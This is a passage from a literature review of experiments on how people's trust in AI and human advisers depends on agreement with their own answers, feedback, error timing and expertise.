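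So people noticed the agreement and seem to have taken it partly as evidence of their own ability. Someone who knows that a model is fairly good can reasonably take its agreement as a sign that she is fairly good too. But here the experimenters had chosen which of two equally accurate models to show each participant, so the agreement was not evidence of ability. Participants who had seen nine matches were no better at the task than those who had seen one.

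### Why the two studies might disagree

No experiment has changed the differences between the two studies one at a time, so any explanation has to come from comparing them.

One difference between the studies is which cases the model's agreement varied on. In Lu and Yin's Experiment 1, the models differed in how often they agreed with people on high-confidence cases. In the re-arrest study, the experimenters controlled agreement only on the hard cases, and people and the model agreed more than 80% of the time on the five easy ones. Even a participant who disagreed with the model on nine of the 10 hard cases would usually have agreed with it on four or five of the easy ones. If people mainly watch for a model that gets obvious cases wrong, nobody in the re-arrest study had much reason to distrust it.

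The hard cases were also a poor test of any model. Participants were right on only 45% of them, slightly worse than chance. By the formula for independent errors, a model that is right 80% of the time would then agree with them on 47% of hard cases, and one that is right 60% of the time would agree on 49%. Someone who understood this would have ignored whether the model agreed with them on these cases. Participants probably didn't understand it, since they rated their confidence at 3.5 out of 5 on hard cases, compared with 3.9 on easy ones. People who trusted that confidence should still have counted some of the disagreements against the model.

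The format of the model's output may have softened the disagreements too. Lu and Yin showed participants only a yes or no. Fogliato and colleagues also showed a probability, and because the hard cases were the ones on which two good models gave opposite predictions, many of these probabilities were presumably close to 50%. A participant who thinks a defendant will probably not be re-arrested has little reason to object to an estimated re-arrest risk of 54%, even though the two predictions count as a disagreement.

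Participants in the re-arrest study had also read in the instructions that the model was well calibrated, with an explanation of what that meant. This is information about the model's performance, though not an accuracy score, and in Lu and Yin's Experiment 2 an overall score was enough to remove the effect of agreement. People who have already been told that a model's probabilities can be trusted have less need to judge the model by their own answers.

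Of the 862 people recruited, 369 failed the attention checks, and the other 493 were spread over 18 versions of the experiment. If they were spread evenly, about 82 people saw each level of agreement without feedback. A comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect as large as Lu and Yin's 0.49 for the switch fraction nearly 90% of the time, but one as large as their 0.34 for the agreement fraction a little under 60% of the time. Chance could easily explain the flat agreement fraction, but it is a less convincing explanation for the switch fraction unless the true effect is smaller than Lu and Yin's estimate.

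Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the low-agreement group may have dismissed the model as error-prone and the high-agreement group may have dismissed it as redundant. That would explain why reliance peaked at a middle level of agreement, if it peaked at all. Finding such a model redundant would be reasonable, but Lu and Yin's high-agreement group had just as much reason to do so and relied on its model more. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that people may not apply to machines the rules they apply to one another, but this is hard to reconcile with Experiment 1 as a general claim.

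The rise in self-confidence may help explain why agreement had a clear effect on reliance in one study and almost none in the other. In Lu and Yin's Experiment 3, reliance followed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate they thought they were. Agreement can raise both estimates, and if it raises them equally, reliance doesn't change. When people are sure of their answers, they have little room to gain confidence in themselves, so agreement should mostly raise their estimate of the model's accuracy. On hard cases, their estimate of their own accuracy has more room to rise, so reliance should increase less. This is still a guess, because Lu and Yin did not ask people to estimate their own accuracy in Experiment 1.

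So if the loan officer was sure of her answers, nine matches in ten will probably make her think better of the model and follow it more. If she was mostly guessing, the matches may only make her think she is good at lending.

### When the model keeps making human mistakes

Neither study closely resembles long-term use, because the early differences between the models disappeared in the second part of each. A real model that makes the same mistakes as its users will probably go on making them. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, studied models that kept the same pattern of errors throughout. They first asked three groups of about 100 people each to judge ages from photographs, predict whether defendants would reoffend, or predict the outcomes of speed dates. They then built models that were equally accurate but erred on different cases.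 "Human-like" models were wrong only on the cases that people most often got wrong, and "anti-human-like" models were wrong only on cases that people found easy.

In the main experiment, 596 participants worked through 25 cases with feedback after each one, then another 25 without feedback. Their first answers matched the human-like models on 74% of cases and the anti-human-like models on 43%. When a human-like model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time, compared with 26% for an anti-human-like model. They also estimated that the human-like models were about six percentage points more accurate, even though they had seen the correct answer to each of the first 25 cases.

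Participants seem to have used the agreement heuristic even with full feedback, but the design allows other explanations. A participant who disagrees with a human-like model has usually given an answer that most people would not give. She may have been less sure of it to begin with, and might have given it up for any model, whatever her earlier experience with that model. The anti-human-like models made mistakes that looked absurd, and the feedback exposed them. Participants may have judged those models harshly for the kind of mistake they made rather than for disagreeing.

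People also favored human-like models more when the advice was wrong. According to the researchers' regression, people switched to correct advice about 47% of the time when it came from a human-like model and about 36% when it came from an anti-human-like one. For wrong advice, the figures were about 34% and 12%. An anti-human-like model is wrong on easy cases, where people can spot the mistake themselves.

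A model with a lower switch fraction can still change more answers overall. When a model disagreed with them, participants were less likely to switch to its answer if it was anti-human-like than if it was human-like. But the anti-human-like models disagreed with them much more often, so participants switched to an anti-human-like model's answer in 15% of all cases and to a human-like model's in 11%.

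### Professionals whose judgment the AI confirms

Most of these participants were online workers with no training in the task. Professionals have more reason to trust their own answers, so an AI that contradicts them might lose their trust faster. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases, along with assessments and triage recommendations (how urgently each patient needed care, and what kind) from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they matched the participants' own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more skeptical of recommendations that didn't match.

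Police officers reacted similarly to a predictive policing system in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). They kept to their intuitive judgment when the system contradicted it, and trusted the system only when it confirmed what they already thought, according to *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), a notice from ALGOPOL, a research project on algorithms in policing. Adding an explanation of the recommendation did not change this.

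Both studies suggest that professionals, too, think better of an AI that agrees with them. But they concern agreement on the case at hand, whereas the agreement heuristic means trusting a model on later cases because it agreed on earlier ones. Accepting a recommendation that matches one's own answer is also weak evidence of reliance, since a psychologist who never changes a diagnosis would accept every matching recommendation. The higher trust ratings are better evidence, since someone who ignored the AI would have no reason to rate it higher when it agreed.

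The link with claimed expertise fits Pescetelli and Yeung's rule that a contradiction counts for more the surer a person is. Whether the link is a bias, as Bashkirova and Krpan call it, depends on whether the professionals are right as often as they think. Bashkirova and Krpan note that professionals who hold on to their own judgment may catch a faulty recommendation, but a less biased AI may have trouble correcting their biases.

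The research lacks a version of Lu and Yin's Experiment 1 with professionals. In such a study, an AI would agree with some professionals more than with others over a series of cases, then give them all the same advice. Lu and Yin warned against assuming that their results would hold for doctors or other experts making higher-stakes decisions.

### Advisers that can argue

A language model can argue for its answer, unlike a speed-dating model that outputs "yes". In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the model to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular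 answer, whether it was true or false, and didn't tell the students.

The first four conversations kept agreement the same and varied accuracy, the reverse of Lu and Yin's Experiment 1. For each student, Jones and colleagues picked the two correct answers and the two wrong answers the student had been most confident in. The assistant always agreed with two of the four. An assistant that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, and one that was always wrong did the opposite. A third kind was right half the time. On the fifth question, which the student had been unsure about, the assistant always disagreed.

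By design, students were right on exactly two of the four questions, so their own answers could not help them tell an always-right assistant from an always-wrong one. They could only tell from the conversations, perhaps by noticing weak arguments or contradictions, and the researchers expected them to do so. Jones and colleagues report that without feedback they didn't, and the always-right assistants were no more persuasive (38%) than the always-wrong ones (48%). When students got feedback after each conversation, they learned to follow the accurate assistants far more.

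We would expect this result if people judged an assistant by agreement, since the agreement was the same for everyone, but also if they ignored the assistant's record entirely. Jones and colleagues did not vary agreement, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

They do raise a difficulty for the heuristic, which works only if a confident person keeps her own answer when the adviser contradicts her, and so counts the adviser as wrong. In the experiment that gave feedback, the first conversation came before any feedback and concerned one of the questions on which students were surest (their average confidence on these was 91%). When the assistant disagreed with them, between 56% and 80% of students, depending on the group, ended that conversation agreeing with it. Confidence did make students less likely to switch. Across all the disagreements in that experiment, each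 additional 10 points of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 11%. But a student who has just been talked out of an answer is unlikely to count the exchange as a mistake by the assistant, and may well remember it as the assistant correcting her.

In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, a bare statement of the assistant's answer, which is close to what Lu and Yin's participants saw, was much less persuasive than a discussion. The results for bare predictions may therefore not carry over to chatbots. Early disagreement lowered reliance on a model that could only state its answer, but a model that can argue may persuade some people to agree with it before they have judged it.

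People also respond to agreement that has nothing to do with their own answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined AI advice that combined several kinds of input, and showed people the suggestion from each input. Participants followed the combined advice more when these suggestions agreed. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the suggestions agreed, so here too agreement made people more willing to follow the AI even though it was no guide to when the AI was right.

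## Can people tell an accurate adviser from one that shares their mistakes?

In Lu and Yin's Experiment 1, all the models were equally accurate, so participants had no difference to detect. Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments with their dot-comparison task, and in the first two they varied the advisers' accuracy as well. The advisers were programs, but participants saw a photograph of a woman and heard a recorded voice for each one. The software adjusted the difficulty of the task until each participant was right about 70% of the time, which let the experimenters control how often each adviser would agree with the participant.

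In every experiment, about half the participants received feedback in the form of a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, which let them work out whether the adviser had been right. The others heard no tone, but everyone saw their own overall score after each block of trials. People in the no-feedback groups therefore knew they were doing better than chance, which matters because agreement is a useful sign of an adviser's accuracy only for people who do better than chance themselves.

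The experimenters measured trust in two ways. After every second block, participants rated each adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and similar qualities. The experimenters also calculated each adviser's *influence*, which is the average change in a participant's confidence after the adviser agreed, minus the average change after she disagreed. If participants ignored an adviser, her influence would be about zero.

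### When the adviser's mistakes are independent

In Experiment 1, 46 people met each of four advisers 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and their errors were independent of the participant's. As with the loan officer's two models, a participant could expect to agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. Over 100 trials with each, a better adviser would agree with the participant more often than a worse one in about seven comparisons out of eight, so agreement was a usable guide to accuracy.

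Participants trusted the more accurate advisers more and were more influenced by them. Neither effect differed reliably between participants who received feedback and those who did not, but with only 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. In the no-feedback group alone, the more accurate advisers had significantly more influence (p = 0.01), but their advantage in trust ratings was not significant (p = 0.07).

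The advisers also differed in whether their confidence predicted their accuracy. Each said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. Two of them, one from each level of accuracy, were always right when sure, while the other two were right equally often whichever phrase they used. Even without feedback, participants were more influenced by the pair whose confidence predicted their accuracy. They could have noticed the difference through agreement, because an adviser who is always right when sure will agree with a participant who is right 70% of the time on 70% of the "I'm sure" trials, and less often on the "I think" trials.

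One of these advisers could be more useful than her accuracy suggests. She was right on only 60% of trials, but she was right every time she was sure and wrong on four out of five of the other trials. Someone who knew this could have been right 90% of the time by following her when she was sure and doing the opposite when she was not. Participants showed little sign of working this out, since they trusted the more accurate advisers more, with no reliable exception for this pair.

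### When accuracy and agreement come apart

When an adviser's errors are independent of the participant's, a more accurate adviser also agrees more often, so Experiment 1 can't show whether people respond to accuracy or agreement. In Experiment 2, with 46 participants, Pescetelli and Yeung separated the two by making each adviser's rate of agreement depend on whether the participant had answered correctly. A participant answers about seven in ten trials correctly. The last two columns show how likely her answer is to be right, given whether the adviser agrees.

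| Adviser | Agrees with the 7 right answers | Agrees with the 3 wrong answers | Participant right if adviser agrees | Participant right if adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 80% | 6.5 | 1.5 | 81% | 25% |
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 92% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% | 5.5 | 2.5 | 69% | 75% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 60% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 63% |

The adviser in the third row shares the participant's mistakes. Each question has only two possible answers, so an adviser is right when she agrees with a right answer or disagrees with a wrong one. In ten trials, this adviser agrees with 5.5 of the participant's seven right answers and disagrees with 0.5 of the three wrong ones, so she is right on six. But she agrees with the participant on eight, because she also endorses 2.5 of the three wrong answers. An adviser who was 60% accurate and made mistakes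 independently of the participant would endorse only 1.2 of them.

This adviser's agreement should not reassure anyone. A participant is right 70% of the time before hearing any advice, 69% when this adviser agrees, and 75% when this adviser disagrees, so the best response is to ignore the advice. The accurate adviser in the second row agrees much less often, but when that adviser disagrees, the participant is wrong more than half the time. A participant who switched answers whenever the accurate adviser disagreed would raise their accuracy from 70% to 80%.

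Without feedback, participants' trust ratings rose with how often an adviser agreed with them, and the adviser's accuracy had no detectable effect. They trusted the adviser who shared their mistakes more than the accurate one who often disagreed with them. A loan officer would make the same error if she preferred a model trained on her own past decisions to one trained on whether borrowers repaid.

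Advisers who agreed with participants more often also influenced them more. Accuracy seemed to matter too, which would mean that people picked up something about accuracy that they did not report. The accuracy result is less secure because it only just reached the 5% significance level and the measure of influence may itself have produced it. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, and easier to sway when unsure. The two accurate advisers disagreed mostly with wrong answers and the two inaccurate advisers mostly with right ones, so the accurate advisers could have moved people more even if participants had trusted all four equally.

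When participants received feedback, accuracy affected their trust ratings more than agreement did, but agreement still raised both trust and influence. The feedback tones showed them that two advisers were equally accurate, yet they preferred the one who agreed with them more often. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that confirmation bias may explain this, with participants giving each agreement more weight than each disagreement.

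### Three ways of keeping score

To see what kind of learning could produce these results, Pescetelli and Yeung ran three simple models on each participant's actual sequence of answers and advice. Each model gives an adviser a score, which is the average, over all encounters, of the estimated chance that she was right. The models differ only in how they estimate that chance:

- The feedback model uses the truth, so the chance is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if she was wrong.
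- The plain-agreement model is the Consensus strategy, so it uses 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.
- The confidence-weighted model uses the participant's confidence p if the adviser agreed and 1 − p if she disagreed.

Suppose a participant is 75% sure, on average, when she is right and 60% sure when she is wrong. For the adviser who shares her mistakes, the confidence-weighted score is

(5.5 × 0.75 + 1.5 × 0.25 + 2.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.62.

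The other scores are 0.65 for the adviser who is accurate and agrees often, 0.58 for the one who is accurate but often disagrees, and 0.55 for the one who is inaccurate and often disagrees. Accuracy adds 0.03 to an adviser's score when the rate of agreement is held fixed, while more agreement adds 0.07 when accuracy is held fixed. Confidence therefore helps to expose shared mistakes, because people are less sure of them, but the adviser who shares the participant's mistakes still outscores the accurate one who often disagrees.

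When the experimenters ran the models on the real data from Experiment 2, the confidence-weighted scores likewise rose a little with accuracy and a lot with agreement, much as influence did without feedback. The plain-agreement scores depended almost entirely on agreement, like the trust ratings. Neither model matches both influence and trust. The feedback model doesn't match the people who had feedback, because they gave advisers credit for agreement, which the model leaves out.

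Across the three no-feedback groups, the confidence-weighted model predicted people's final confidence better than the plain-agreement model did (p = 0.009). But the choice of model explained only about half a percent of the variation in how well the predictions fit. Experiment 1 doesn't distinguish between the models, because both give the more accurate advisers higher scores there.

### Equal advisers, different timing

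Experiment 3 was meant to be a cleaner test of whether people weight agreement by confidence. Each of its three advisers was right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant on 58% of trials, but they differed in which of her right answers they agreed with. The adviser Pescetelli and Yeung call "bias-sharing" agreed with 80% of the right answers she was most sure of and 60% of those she was least sure of. The "anti-bias" adviser agreed with 60% of the former and 80% of the latter, and the "unbiased" adviser agreed with 70% of her right answers however sure she was.

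The advisers' names are a little misleading, because all three agreed with the participant 30% of the time when she was wrong. The bias-sharing adviser therefore did not share more of her mistakes than the others did. The experiment is about the timing of agreement and, unlike Experiment 2, does not test whether people can detect shared errors.

Among the 23 people analyzed without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser received the highest trust ratings and had the most influence. This partly fits the idea that agreement counts for more when people are sure. The confidence-weighted model clearly predicts more trust in the bias-sharing adviser than in the anti-bias one, but that difference was not significant in the human data, even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.07). Participants instead showed a clear difference between the bias-sharing and unbiased advisers, which the model scored about equally.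 The influence comparison, at least, avoids the problem in Experiment 2, because Pescetelli and Yeung used only trials on which participants were moderately sure.

The 25 people with feedback trusted the anti-bias adviser most and the bias-sharing one least. All three advisers were equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference. But the anti-bias adviser was the most informative, because she tended to confirm right answers that the participant might otherwise have abandoned, while the bias-sharing adviser mostly confirmed what the participant was already sure of. People with feedback seem to have noticed how much each adviser added to their own judgment.

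### When everyone judges everyone else this way

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated networks of agents that advised one another on questions with two possible answers. After each exchange, an agent moved its trust in its partner a tenth of the way toward 1 if the partner had been right, or toward 0 if the partner had been wrong. Without feedback, the agent used an estimate based on agreement instead.

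When the agents had no biases, judging each other by agreement led them to trust the more accurate agents, even though none of them ever learned the right answer. Inaccurate agents were poor at telling which partners were accurate, as the formula predicts for judges whose accuracy is close to chance.

The experimenters then created two equally accurate groups, one inclined to expect A and the other B. With frequent feedback, agents came to trust both groups about equally. As feedback became rarer, they trusted their own group more than the other, especially when the evidence was weak and their prior expectations decided most answers. Random noise in their judgments reduced this gap, but only because the agents then trusted everyone less.

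Halfway through some simulations, the agents began to revise their biases based on experience. If they met partners at random and gave all advice full weight, both groups lost their biases even without feedback, because each agent heard from both sides. If they instead sought out the partners they trusted most, the biases could survive even when feedback followed 80% of decisions. When feedback was rare, the two groups could drift to opposite extremes, each consulting mainly its own members.

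### Choosing whom to ask

The most damaging results in these simulations came when agents chose their own advisers, which people in the dot experiments could not do. Jaquiery and Yeung studied that choice in nine online experiments and analyzed data from 360 people. Participants first got to know two advisers, one at a time. Then, on each question, they gave their own answer and chose which adviser to hear from.

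Three of the experiments used the dot task without feedback. The other six used questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, three with feedback and three without. In each set of three, one experiment offered a choice between a more and a less accurate adviser, one between a more and a less agreeable adviser, and one between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. The table shows how often participants picked the adviser named first. Asterisks mark results that differ significantly from 50%.

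| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeable | 54% | 49% | 83%* |

Without feedback, people modestly preferred an adviser who agreed with them more. They also preferred the more accurate adviser in the dot task, but not in the dates task, probably because of how often that adviser agreed with them. In the dot task, participants met each adviser 60 times, and the more accurate one agreed with them about five more times. In the dates task, they met each adviser only 15 times and got just 59% of their own answers right, so the more accurate adviser would agree with them only about 0.5 more times on average, too small a difference for anyone to notice reliably.

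The test in the bottom row is the hardest. In the dot version, the accurate adviser was right on 80% of trials and agreed with participants on 63%. The agreeable adviser agreed with them 80% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, and so was right on 63%. Its advice carried no information, much like that of the adviser in Experiment 2 who shared participants' mistakes. In the dates version, participants marked a year on a timeline. The accurate adviser's answers clustered around the correct year, and the agreeable adviser's clustered around the participant's own answer.

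With feedback, people picked the accurate adviser 83% of the time, the strongest preference in the series. Without feedback, they had no preference on average, but individuals ranged from always picking the accurate adviser to always picking the agreeable one.

Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people to prefer the agreeable adviser when they got no feedback, and either agreement-based model would predict the same. With the confidence levels used above, the confidence-weighted model would give the agreeable adviser in the dot task a score of 0.62 and the accurate one 0.59. One explanation is that some people detected accuracy while others favored agreement, and the two preferences canceled out. The wide spread of choices in the dot task supports this, because in the other dot experiments most people's choices stayed close to an even split. Jaquiery and Yeung also suggest that an adviser who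 agrees even when you are guessing may seem suspicious. But people may have had arbitrary preferences unrelated to the quality of the advice. Each person took part in only one experiment, so nobody knows whether someone who favored the agreeable adviser would do so again.

Picking an adviser is also different from trusting one. A participant who expects an adviser to repeat her own answer has little reason to ask, however much she trusts that adviser.

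Choosing the agreeable adviser meant getting less useful advice. While getting to know the advisers in the dot task, people became about five percentage points more accurate after hearing from the accurate one and about one point less accurate after hearing from the agreeable one. In the timeline task, the accurate adviser reduced people's average error by almost 10 years, and the agreeable one reduced it by about a year and a half.

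It is less certain that feedback removes the preference for agreement. People with feedback chose the more agreeable adviser 52% of the time, against 63% without it, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. The less agreeable adviser was also slightly more accurate (71% against 67%), so feedback gave people a small reason to choose it. In Pescetelli and Yeung's Experiment 2, agreement raised trust even when people had feedback. Feedback clearly helps people find the more accurate adviser, but when two advisers are about equally accurate, agreement may still affect which one they choose.

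### From people to machines

Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers looked and sounded like people, and people may respond differently to an adviser they know is a machine. *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) compared responses to human and machine advisers. Researchers scanned the brains of 25 participants while they watched people and algorithms predict whether an imaginary investment would rise or fall. Participants bet a dollar on whether each prediction would be right, then saw the outcome.

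Each forecaster had a fixed chance of being right, so the best way to judge one was to count its successes and failures. But judging by the model that best fit their bets, people seemed to revise their opinion of a forecaster twice, first when they saw whether its prediction matched their own view and again when they saw the outcome. They did this for human forecasters and algorithms alike, which is further evidence that agreement affects people's judgment even with full feedback.

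There was also a difference. When a human forecaster was right, participants gave more credit if they had probably agreed with the prediction, but they gave algorithms no such bonus. They were also harsher on algorithms than on people after some wrong predictions. Boorman and colleagues are inconsistent about which ones, describing them in some places as predictions the participant agreed with and in others as predictions the participant disagreed with. The study was small, and the researchers inferred each participant's view of the investment from a model instead of asking for it on every trial. It would be a mistake to conclude that agreement earns machines nothing, since Lu and Yin's participants, who had no feedback, clearly thought better of a model that agreed with them. (The re-arrest study by Fogliato and colleagues is weaker evidence either way.)

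Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested machines that shared people's mistakes. Some of their machines were right on 84% of cases, while others were only as accurate as a majority vote among people, which averaged about 67% across the three tasks. Participants, who had feedback on the first 25 cases, estimated the difference at 14.5 percentage points, close to the true 17. But they also imagined the six-point advantage for human-like machines, so the kind of mistake a machine made still distorted their judgment.

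The researchers also included machines that made mistakes at random. Participants rated human-like machines as more predictable than these, but not significantly more accurate or useful. They rated anti-human-like machines lower than the random ones on all three. So the imagined difference in accuracy came mostly from marking down machines that got easy cases wrong, and only slightly from giving extra credit to machines that shared people's mistakes. But when a machine contradicted them, participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to adopt its answer if it was human-like than if its mistakes were random. Here too, unusual first answers may explain part of the gap.

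Participants would have benefited more from anti-human-like machines, which were right where people tend to be wrong, if they had known when to follow their advice. These machines raised participants' accuracy slightly more than human-like ones did, though the difference only just reached significance. They helped people correct mistakes on hard cases but led some to abandon right answers on easy ones. When either the participant or the machine had the right answer, participants were less likely to end up with it if the machine was anti-human-like.

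People may also fail to recognize when an AI is more accurate than they are. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) simulates a rule for choosing between a person's answer and the AI's. The rule uses only the person's confidence and how well the AI does on the question. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it would have raised accuracy from about 85.1% to 87.7%, close to the 88.4% that the AI achieved alone. The rule relied on the AI more than people did, so the gain is consistent with people having trusted it too little. The benefit depends on a strong AI, and greater trust in a weaker one could easily do harm.

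In Pescetelli and Yeung's Experiment 2, people without feedback appeared to respond a little to an adviser's accuracy in their behavior but not in their ratings. Jones and colleagues found nearly the reverse with conversational AI. Their participants without feedback rated assistants that argued for wrong answers as less persuasive and more deceptive than accurate ones, but relied on them no less. In another of their experiments, with human advisers, people's estimates of how often an adviser had erred tracked the adviser's actual record, but their reliance did not. Some of these people had apparently noticed that something was wrong with the advice and followed it anyway.

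## Do the first cases count for more than later ones?

The claim that early agreement counts for more than later agreement is separate from the claim that people trust a model more when it agrees with them. Suppose two loan officers review the same 50 applications with the same model, and the model agrees with each of them on 35. One officer gets most of her matches in the first half and the other in the second half. If only the amount of agreement matters, they should end up with the same opinion of the model. If first cases count for more, the officer with the early matches should think more highly of it. Lu and Yin's Experiment 1 doesn't show which is true, because it varied how much a model agreed with people early on, not the order in which they saw the same matches and mismatches.

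If a model's accuracy stays the same, early cases are no more informative about it than later ones, and giving them extra weight only makes the estimate noisier. If an officer has 50 cases and gives each of the first 10 three times the weight of each later one, her estimate is about as uncertain as one from 38 equally weighted cases.

She could still have reasons to weight cases unequally. If the developers keep updating the model, recent cases are a better guide to how accurate it is now. But her answers on the first cases are the most independent check she will have, because the model has not yet influenced her judgment. Neither reason matters much in a 20-minute experiment with a program that doesn't change.

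### Errors first or errors last

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier. An entomologist on the team had written the names, 19 right and 21 wrong. She had also highlighted the parts of each picture that she would use to identify the animal, and participants saw these highlights as the classifier's explanation. Some participants saw all the right names first and then all the wrong ones, while others saw the reverse. All participants judged for themselves whether each name was right, and after every five photographs they rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 7.

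The researchers analyzed data from 55 experts, who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and 56 novices, who knew little or nothing about it. The order of the cases significantly affected the experts' average trust (p < 0.001) but not the novices'. Experts who saw the errors first trusted the classifier less than any other group did.

That difference in average trust does not show that early cases counted for more. Someone who simply kept a running score, giving every photograph equal weight, would have had these scores along the way:

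| Photographs seen | Share right so far, right names first | Share right so far, wrong names first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The running score averages about 80% in one order and 17% in the other over the eight points at which participants rated their trust. So average trust should differ between the orders even among people with no bias toward first impressions.

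Judgments made after the last photograph are better evidence, because by then the running scores are equal. The experts' estimates of the classifier's overall accuracy still depended on the order (p < 0.001), which Nourani and colleagues attribute to first impressions. In a trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order just missed significance (p = 0.055).

Trust also fell more readily than it rose. For experts who saw the right names first, the classifier's running score fell by about 53 points between the first rating and the last, and they lost a good deal of trust. For those who saw the wrong names first, the score rose by about 48 points, but they gained only a little trust. In written comments, 21 of the 28 experts in the first group said their trust had fallen, while only eight of the 27 in the second said theirs had risen. Another 11 in the second group said they did not trust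 the classifier at all. One expert noticed the improvement but had already given up on the classifier because its early mistakes were "too scandalous".

Some of this could happen if errors affect people's judgment more than successes do, whenever they occur. That alone would not explain why the experts' final accuracy estimates depended on order. It is also unclear whether early errors lowered those estimates or early successes raised them. Finding out requires a third group that sees steady performance throughout. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) includes such a group in its experiments on people debugging a model.

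### An error has to look like an error

An expert who recognizes a butterfly disagrees when a classifier misnames it, but a novice with no name in mind has no answer to compare with the classifier's. To her, 21 wrong names followed by 19 right ones look much like 19 right names followed by 21 wrong ones. If she spotted one error in five, she would notice about four of the 21 and estimate the classifier's accuracy at about 90%. The novices in the study did overestimate its accuracy, whichever order they saw.

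The experts and novices differed in other ways too. Most of the novices were computing students, who may already have had more faith in software. Still, the researchers suggest that novices who could recognize the errors might have reacted as the experts did.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers further evidence that people have to notice an error before it lowers their trust. Participants read a model's step-by-step reasoning, some of which contained planted errors. Those who spotted an error reported much less trust than those who missed it, who trusted the model almost as much as people did when the reasoning was sound. People were most likely to miss an error and still rely heavily on the model when the error was an omission. This happened in 27.5% of the trials that contained an omission, compared with 14.5% for contradictions. The study did not vary the order of errors, and people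 who already trusted the model may have checked its reasoning less carefully. But agreement with the model's output influenced trust more than any other factor, even when the reasoning was flawed.

Knowing a subject protects people from trusting a bad model, but it can also give them a bad first impression of an accurate one. That impression depends on the errors they think they see. If a loan officer's first few cases happen to be of a kind she misjudges, an accurate model will seem to her to start with a run of mistakes.

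### Strengths first or weaknesses first

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with a task that needed no special knowledge. Participants had 30 cooking videos and a program that could search them for actions such as cutting a carrot. Anyone could catch the program's errors by watching the videos. Participants had to decide whether the kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things that the program recognized well, and four involved things that it often missed or misidentified, such as pineapples. Some participants began with rules that the program handled well, and others with rules that it handled badly.

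Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the program's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. Order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes. Nourani and colleagues conclude that seeing strengths first led people to over-rely on the program. They did not directly measure how often people accepted wrong search results, but they note that participants who saw strengths first also reported using the program's explanations more. Tiredness could have contributed too, since these participants came last to the rules on which the program was unreliable.

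Participants who saw the program's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated how well it detected the things it was good at and were less sure of those estimates. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged its weaknesses. Early failures seem to have made people more careful by giving them too low an opinion of the program, which helped on this task but could hurt on one where the program was usually right.

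Half the participants also saw explanations: the video segments behind each result, the actions the program had detected and its confidence in each component. These explanations did not reduce mistakes or correct the underestimates. With or without them, participants correctly predicted whether the program would match particular images to a search about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations made participants more confident in these predictions and let them check each rule with fewer searches.

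### After a single mistake

Other researchers have varied when a single error, or a few errors, occurred. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on how people respond to a substantial error by a predictive algorithm. An early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. When people had more control over how they used the predictions, timing made no significant difference.

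In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Their trust fell after both early and late errors but soon returned. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

A running score would behave much like reliance did in this study. If the only error comes on the second of 14 cases, the score drops to 50% and then climbs to 93% by the end. If it comes on the twelfth case, the score only falls to 92%. We would therefore expect a sharp drop in reliance after an early error, followed by recovery, from someone who gives every case equal weight. A lasting drop, as in *When Algorithms Err*, is stronger evidence that early cases count for more, especially if it continues after many correct predictions.

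*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that later cases count for more. Its 364 participants acted as military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no errors or one false alarm, which came on the first image, the last image or one in between. Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last.

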